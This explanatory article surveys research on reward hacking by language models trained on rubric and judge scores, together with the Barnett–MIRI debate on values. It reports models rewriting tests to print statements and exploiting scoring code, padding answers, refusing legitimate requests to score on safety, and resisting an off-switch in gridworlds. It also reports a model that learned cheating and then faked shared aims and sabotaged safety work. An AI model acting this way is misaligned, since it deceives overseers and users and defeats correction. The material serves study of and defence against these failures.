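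The remaining 29 per cent were imprecise matches, where the judge accepted answers that made a related claim or were merely on the right topic. For example, an answer that describes how the heart works harder during pregnancy could earn credit this way.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total. A better judge therefore makes fewer mistakes of the same types.

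Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require expensive judges. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, sample answers, and measure how likely the model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averaged per token so that long answers don't dominate. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. With the weak judge, Δ peaked midway through training and then stalled or fell. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores, while the training reward did not indicate when to stop.

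The same experiment shows that the model had absorbed little of the rubric. With the medical criteria in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the reference judges. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the criteria in its prompt. Users can't supply the criteria themselves, because the criteria describe the answer they are looking for.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

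Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. When the three reference judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

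| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The reason is probably that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28 to 43 per cent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 52 to 50 per cent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

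Suppose a rubric has 30 criteria of equal weight, and one of them is "contains no incorrect statements". A new paragraph that meets two more criteria but includes a false claim gains 2/30 and loses 1/30, so the reward goes up. Once the answer has failed the criterion about errors, further false claims don't lower the reward. The designer can't easily fix this by listing every possible error, because there are too many ways for an answer to be misleading, rambling or overconfident.

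Safety disclaimers rose more than any other category, from 26 to 60 per cent of the available weight, while the safety rating fell slightly. A model can easily satisfy a rubric for caution by advising the user to see a doctor, even if the rest of the answer is careless.

The preference for the untrained model depends partly on how the researchers defined quality. They told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to favour a short, accurate answer over a long list with several mistakes. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 per cent of their weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but the researchers ran training only once per setting and didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to test the cause.

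### Exploiting ambiguous wording

Shan and Shao call such failures linguistic reward hacking, meaning specification gaming that exploits the wording of a rubric. They trace it to the ambiguity and underspecification of ordinary language. The meaning of a word such as "helpful" depends on what the user needs, and criteria usually name a quality without defining how to recognise it.

One survey distinguishes three ways a model can game a rubric. The model can pad its answers to seem complete. It can satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing legitimate requests to score well on safety. It can also repeat the rubric's own words, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without having checked anything.

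The meaning of a criterion can also shift during training while its text stays the same. Shan and Shao give the example of "harmlessness" in Constitutional AI, whose meaning moved in practice from avoiding harm towards refusing anything sensitive. They propose to detect such shifts by scoring a fixed set of responses at intervals and checking whether the ranking has changed. This would catch a judge whose standards change, but it would miss a policy that finds new ways to satisfy an unchanged judge, because the fixed set contains no examples of the new behaviour.

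More precise criteria leave less room for interpretation. In one system that the survey covers, the instruction to ensure mathematical accuracy became a criterion that the answer must be 144. "Be considerate" cannot be made that exact, so the survey also suggests training on several plausible versions of a rubric, which would make the wording of any one version harder to exploit. The survey presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

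### Dropping criteria at random

A related fix is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that a fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. If a tidy bulleted summary always earns credit for being "well-organized", the model learns to put one in every answer. At each training step, their method ignores a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

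They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in per cent. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | Peak, full rubric | Late average, full rubric | Late average, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
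| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The largest science model still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In every row, stopping at the peak with the full rubric would have been better than continuing with dropout. To find the peak, a developer needs the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as the training judge but only has to grade occasional tests.

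The medical gains may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they repeated the run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2, a gain of 3 points and the largest medical gain in the paper. The second scored 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. The 7-point gain for the largest science model is harder to dismiss, though it also comes from a single run.

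Random dropout works less well when several criteria express the same requirement, because at least one of them often remains. If each of two such criteria has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25 per cent of the time. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole requirement is removed half the time. It raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. However, the largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated medical runs, and block dropout would have been slightly worse than the better one.

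### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself, because a model can make up for missing the most important decision by adding easy advice. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a model trained on such a reward replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the answer not bury the referral in a mass of text.

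Before training the model, the researchers measured this incentive by editing its answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3.

Their repair, called protocol-level rubrics, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency, investigating the cause and deciding what to do next. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the credit for that group. If *q_i* is 1 when the answer complies with criterion *i*, the reward before the failure clauses is

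$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where *W_k* is the total weight of group *k*. Suppose a group has three criteria with a weight of 1 each. In an ordinary sum, each one earns a point by itself. Under the new rule, the first two earn nothing until the answer also meets the third, which then earns all 3 points. With protocol-level rubrics, the needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points instead of raising it, while naming an extra item still earned 2.2.

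The main medical experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each reward. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. A language model rather than a clinician applied both sets of criteria.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
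| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of it. The full method recovered 38 per cent, but so did the much simpler approach of having the judge read the whole list and give one score. In science, where criteria often require an answer to derive a result instead of just mentioning it, the full method recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

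Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the same reversal to missing criteria, and these results are consistent with both that explanation and a problem in how the criteria are combined. Changing only the way they are combined raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points. But most of the 28-point loss remained, and the failure clauses add prohibitions that the original rubric lacked. Credit also still adds up across groups, so the model keeps adding material. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

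The reversal doesn't occur in every subject. In creative and practical writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not explain why. In medicine, the model with the highest appropriateness score, 66.3, was trained without any reward, by imitating a set of good answers. It scored well above the untrained model on appropriateness but below it on a test of medical exam questions.

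## Whether understanding a value makes a system act on it

A current language model can usually explain why a robot should not block a corridor or startle people, even if nobody has written a penalty for either. It could therefore supply many of the judgments that a hand-written reward leaves out. But a designer still has to find out whether those judgments are good enough to train on, and whether the trained system will act on them. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have argued over which of these two questions was supposed to be the hard one.

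### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so he gives it a formula that makes a reset less likely the farther his mother gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

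This formula works like a hand-written reward that uses one feature, distance, as a proxy for rescue. If the owner adds a penalty for explosions, his mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. The device also has a Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which the owner presses the button. In the story, a burning beam kills him before he can reach it. A penalty for human disapproval therefore favors outcomes in which the disapproval is never recorded, whether or not those outcomes are good.

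People don't rule out such outcomes in their instructions because they would never consider them as options. A neighbour asked to get someone's mother out of a building doesn't think of blowing it up. Yudkowsky lists many other things the owner cares about, including whether his mother is burned or traumatised and whether the rescue leads to the death of the family dog, a stranger or a murderer. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A full description of the owner's values would be finite, because his brain is finite, but very long.

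In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the story as a claim that a superintelligent machine would struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the story is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much a developer has to get a machine to want.

### Barnett's challenge

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that GPT-4 should make them think alignment is easier than they had expected.

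Barnett's argument distinguishes understanding human values from identifying them. A machine that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. Identifying them means having a function that people can use to rate how good a described outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. He expected later models that also accept images to be an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. A designer could then use such a model as a judge instead of listing everything a system shouldn't damage, such as vases and flower beds.

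Barnett quoted a 2016 paper by Soares to show that MIRI had considered this difficult. Soares wrote there that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares treated writing the objective and making the machine pursue it as separate tasks, and Barnett concluded that MIRI had expected both to be hard.

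Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI not to understand them. A year later, he wrote that his language had been careless. He restated his main point, which was that many people around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a slightly wrong goal literally and to an extreme, whereas current language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. This version covers what models do as well as what they can judge, so evidence that models exploit their rewards counts directly against it.

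### The replies from MIRI

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the hard part was shaping what it prefers, and that the complexity of human values adds to the difficulty because developers must get a large, detailed target into the machine's preferences, where a small error could matter.

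Soares answered similarly and pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he warns that a machine may be intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended. Bensinger quoted the same abstract in another exchange. The warning supports MIRI's account of its earlier position, but it doesn't refute Barnett's claim that MIRI had also expected trouble with writing the objective.

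Soares also questioned whether GPT-4's judgments could serve as an objective. He accepted that GPT-4 can answer ethical questions nearly as well as ordinary people. But knowing that someone should call an ambulance for a woman in labour doesn't identify a goal that stays good when a very capable system pursues it as hard as it can. Ordinary people can't state such a goal directly either. Gao and colleagues' experiments show a modest version of this problem, in which reward models ranked ordinary responses usefully but became misleading once a policy optimised against them.

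One critic compared consulting GPT-4 to dialling a random telephone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That instruction is also very short, yet nobody thinks it solves the problem. Another participant replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model could be part of the system and use all the information the system has. This reply answers the objection about speed and context, but it doesn't address what happens when training searches for outcomes that the model wrongly approves of.

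Another objection is that a better model of the world also makes wrong goals easier to represent. If a robot trains on a judge's verdicts, "be careful" and "look careful to the judge" might earn the same reward in every training episode. A more capable robot can represent both more easily, so its greater understanding doesn't determine which it learns.

### Where the two sides agree

| Question | Barnett | His critics |
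|---|---|---|
| Can GPT-4 answer moral questions about as well as ordinary people? | Nearly | Soares agrees |
| Did language ability arrive earlier than MIRI expected? | Yes | Bensinger says that he and Yudkowsky did not predict it |
| Does good judgment show that a model cares about human values? | No | No |
| Is human-level judgment good enough as an objective? | Yes, as a standard for this part of the problem | Soares says that it may fail under strong optimisation |

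Yudkowsky called the central role of language models a small reason for optimism, because human-language sentences might become an essential part of how an AI thinks. But he considered the success of deep learning a much larger reason for pessimism, because people can't see how the resulting networks work. He also wanted an AI to value low impact and accepting correction, but he thought the training data lacked such values because people don't hold them. Another participant replied that people write about these ideas often enough for a model to learn them.

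Part of the dispute is over what "human values" means. A language model can supply many of the answers people give when asked about their values. But some use the term to mean what people would want after long and careful reflection, and nobody has a list of correct answers to test the model against in that sense.

The participants also suggested evidence that could change their minds. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they do so robustly. He meant that a model should not also care about something else, such as accurate prediction, and that its concern should persist in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist attempts to talk them out of their rules without relying on separate input and output filters.

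When Barnett asked him for a prediction, Soares offered a different test. He didn't expect the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, to work out on their own that a superintelligent machine needs an indirect objective, such as what people would want on reflection. He considered this only loosely related to the dispute. The test mainly measures original thinking, so a failure would reveal little about whether a robot can learn to be considerate.

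A more direct test is to train a system extensively on a language model's judgments and have other people or models check its behaviour. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, training made the medical model's answers better satisfy a strong judge's criteria, but independent judges rated them lower overall. This supports Soares's worry about optimisation. The judge may still have had the relevant knowledge, because the same kind of model could recognise the problem when it graded without the rubric.

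Researchers can also look for systems that describe the right behaviour but do something else. Training affects this, because a model that mostly imitates people may copy their restraint along with their skills. A character in the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* calls agents built on such models "a statistical mirror of human common sense". But further training on a score can reward behaviour that a considerate person would avoid.

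### Cheating that a model can recognise

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described this mismatch between understanding and action in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (June 2025). Some leading models at the time raised their scores on programming and research tasks by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the work. When METR asked a model about such behaviour, the model answered that this was not what the user wanted.

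This is strong evidence that a model can have the relevant knowledge and still not act on it. A better explanation of the user's intentions wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the model could already state them. But the question may have prompted a judgment that played no part in the original attempt, just as people recognise some mistakes only when someone asks about them. The answer therefore doesn't prove that the model considered the user's wishes at the time and decided to ignore them.

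### The AI Safety Gridworlds with language models

The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, give the agent an observed reward and keep a hidden score for whether it behaved as intended. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* converted nine of these games to text in June 2026. In five of them, the hidden score differs from the observed reward, while the other four test whether the agent copes with hazards and changed conditions.

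The tests covered GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before acting. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but in the main tests they didn't explain the goal or what counted as safe. The table gives the hidden score followed by the observed reward.

| Game | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking | Approximate maximum |
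|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 0.4 / 14.8 | 13.4 / 28.1 | 5.4 / 22.5 | 12.3 / 25.8 | 40 / 40 |
| Off-switch | −45.9 / −46.6 | −17.8 / −33.4 | 30.4 / −8.9 | 41.3 / −1.6 | 40 / 40 |
| Pushing a box | 28.5 / 37.4 | 34.8 / 41.2 | 34.1 / 42.4 | 22.8 / 32.3 | 45 / 45 |
| Boat race | −14.0 / −19.0 | 12.7 / 9.4 | −9.1 / −19.9 | 48.4 / 24.1 | 45 / 50 |
| Watering tomatoes | 3.6 / 10.7 | 3.4 / 13.3 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 3.8 / 7.8 | 15 / 55 |

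In the absent-supervisor game, a short route crosses a forbidden area. The observed reward penalizes crossing it only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always does. All four models' observed rewards were higher than their hidden scores, but the models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that deliberately exploited the supervisor's absence would have taken the long route when the supervisor was present, so these models may not have understood the penalty.

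The boat race rewards an agent for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, although the intended task is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini often stepped onto one arrow and back again, much like the boat that circled to collect points. In one episode it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Its observed reward was far below the maximum, so going back and forth was a poor strategy even for collecting reward.

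A model can also score well because it has misunderstood the task. Qwen3 Thinking did best in the off-switch game, where a safe agent doesn't resist being shut down, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile, marked "I", for an item to collect and walked straight into it. When it was shut down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

The missing goal seriously limits what the results can show about the dispute between Barnett and MIRI, because a model that hasn't been told to complete laps isn't disobeying an instruction it understands. The researchers therefore told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, and its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3 Thinking scored 48.4 without this instruction, and the researchers conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause of the failure. But the one-sentence instruction closed more than half of the gap between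 the two models, so telling a model what people wanted made a large difference in this game, though it didn't guarantee good play.

### Training that never reaches the intended behaviour

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games. Before training, the models did badly on both observed reward and the hidden score. In the absent-supervisor game, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward to about 40 and its hidden score to about 25, but the model still took the forbidden shortcut. Results were worse in the boat race, where the two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero.

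The training algorithm, GRPO, compared four attempts at a time. If the agent stepped back and forth over an arrow in all four, the algorithm had no completed lap to compare them with, so it could only reinforce the best version of that behaviour.

The researchers tried to correct this by giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, but this made no difference because there was no completed lap or safe route to reward. Increasing the agent's memory of its own moves from 2 steps to 10 also failed. A small bonus for more random word choices had almost no effect on the exploits, while one ten times larger made the output incoherent. Varying individual words doesn't make an agent follow a different route long enough to find out where it leads.

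The reward itself can also cause misunderstanding. In another game, *Island Navigation*, reaching the goal and entering the water both end the episode, and the agent loses a point for every step. Dying quickly therefore lost fewer points than wandering, and the smaller models learned to enter the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. The largest model learned to reach the goal in one run, but did not do so reliably across runs.

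These results show how a reward can lead a capable agent into a bad habit before it tries the intended behaviour. They are weaker evidence that an agent can understand a value and ignore it, because the trained agents may never have connected their actions to that value.

### A concept of cheating that training leaves intact

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, examined the internals of two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3 billion), while the models learned to cheat on programming tasks. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The researchers allowed the models to edit the test code but never suggested that they should.

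From the start of training, both models tried to rewrite the tests. At first they usually wrote tests that their own programs failed, so cheating earned little reward. They then tried to solve the problems honestly for a while, but many were too hard for them. After about 25 training steps, they returned to cheating and replaced the tests with print statements that couldn't fail. This pattern appeared in five runs of each model.

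When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, while Llama still went back to cheating. In another experiment, both models returned to cheating sooner when the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training update was lowered from 50 to 10. The amount of reward available for honest work therefore affected whether cheating took over, even though the models' initial knowledge was the same.

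To study that knowledge, the researchers wrote pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed mainly in whether they described an illegitimate shortcut. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity on the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. This direction was almost identical before and after training (cosine similarity of at least 0.99), whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

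The direction also distinguished cheating from other attempts. A randomly chosen cheating attempt had a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen non-cheating one about 97 per cent of the time. Directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality, did little better than chance. The models therefore kept an internal distinction related to shortcuts while their behaviour changed greatly. This doesn't establish that they understood the user's objection to cheating, since a model can represent a shortcut without representing it as wrong. Wu and Tang also acknowledge that a developer could prevent this exploit more simply by not letting the model edit its tests.

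They used the shortcut score to change the training reward:

$$r' = r - \alpha\max(z,0)$$

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds its group's average, and α sets the size of the penalty. An honest solution and a successful cheat both earn 3.5 points under the original reward. With α at 2, a successful cheat one standard deviation above average earns only 1.5. Wu and Tang report that this penalty suppressed cheating more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activity as it wrote. The model already contained information that could identify the cheating, but that information affected learning only after the researchers used it in the reward.

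### When learned cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can also change behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) studied this by giving a language model information about ways to cheat, then training it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that contained known loopholes. The model learned to use the loopholes for reward.

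The model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious requests or tried to sabotage safety work, although the programming training had not rewarded these actions. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Ordinary safety training on conversations improved the model's answers in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

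The reward only gave high scores to programs that appeared to pass, with no instruction to deceive or sabotage anyone. The behaviours it directly favoured therefore can't explain the spread. Training also changed how the model behaved in situations where the reward didn't apply.

One remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model in the instructions for the training tasks that exploiting the loophole is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to exploit it, but the researchers found that the other kinds of misbehaviour became much less common.

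### Why the wording changes the lesson

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns which answers to give to particular prompts. The instruction is part of the prompt, so changing the instruction changes the situation in which the model receives its reward, even if the answer and the score stay the same. For example, cheating on the tests goes against the request when a user asks for a working program, but follows it when the user has said that any way of passing the tests is acceptable.

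A simplified example shows why this could affect unrelated behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that an assistant respects users' wishes and a 5 per cent chance that it doesn't. After an ordinary request, a respectful assistant cheats 2 per cent of the time and a disrespectful one 40 per cent. If the observer sees the assistant cheat, the probability that it is disrespectful rises to about 51 per cent by Bayes' rule. But if the user allows cheating and both kinds of assistant then cheat 80 per cent of the time, seeing it cheat leaves the probability at 5 per cent.

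Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but a language model has learned from human writing that some actions tend to occur together, and that permission changes what an action indicates about a person. Rewarding unauthorised cheating may strengthen a general tendency to disregard people's wishes, while rewarding permitted cheating can strengthen a tendency to follow instructions, including unusual ones. This explanation fits the reduction in other misbehaviour, but the reduction alone doesn't prove the explanation is correct.

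Inoculation leaves the flawed reward in place, so the model can still learn the exploit, and a user who wants honest work still needs protection against it. The developer also has to suspect a loophole exists to write an instruction that covers it. Permission that is harmless in a test program could be dangerous if it applied to tools with access to real systems.

The result also complicates the usual separation between specifying a value and getting a system to pursue it. A designer might write a good description of careful behaviour, then reward careless answers that a judge mistakenly approves. Trained on both together, the model could learn that it doesn't have to follow such descriptions. It might still understand the word "careful" well, as Wu and Tang's models still understood the shortcut concept, but training would have made that understanding affect its actions less.
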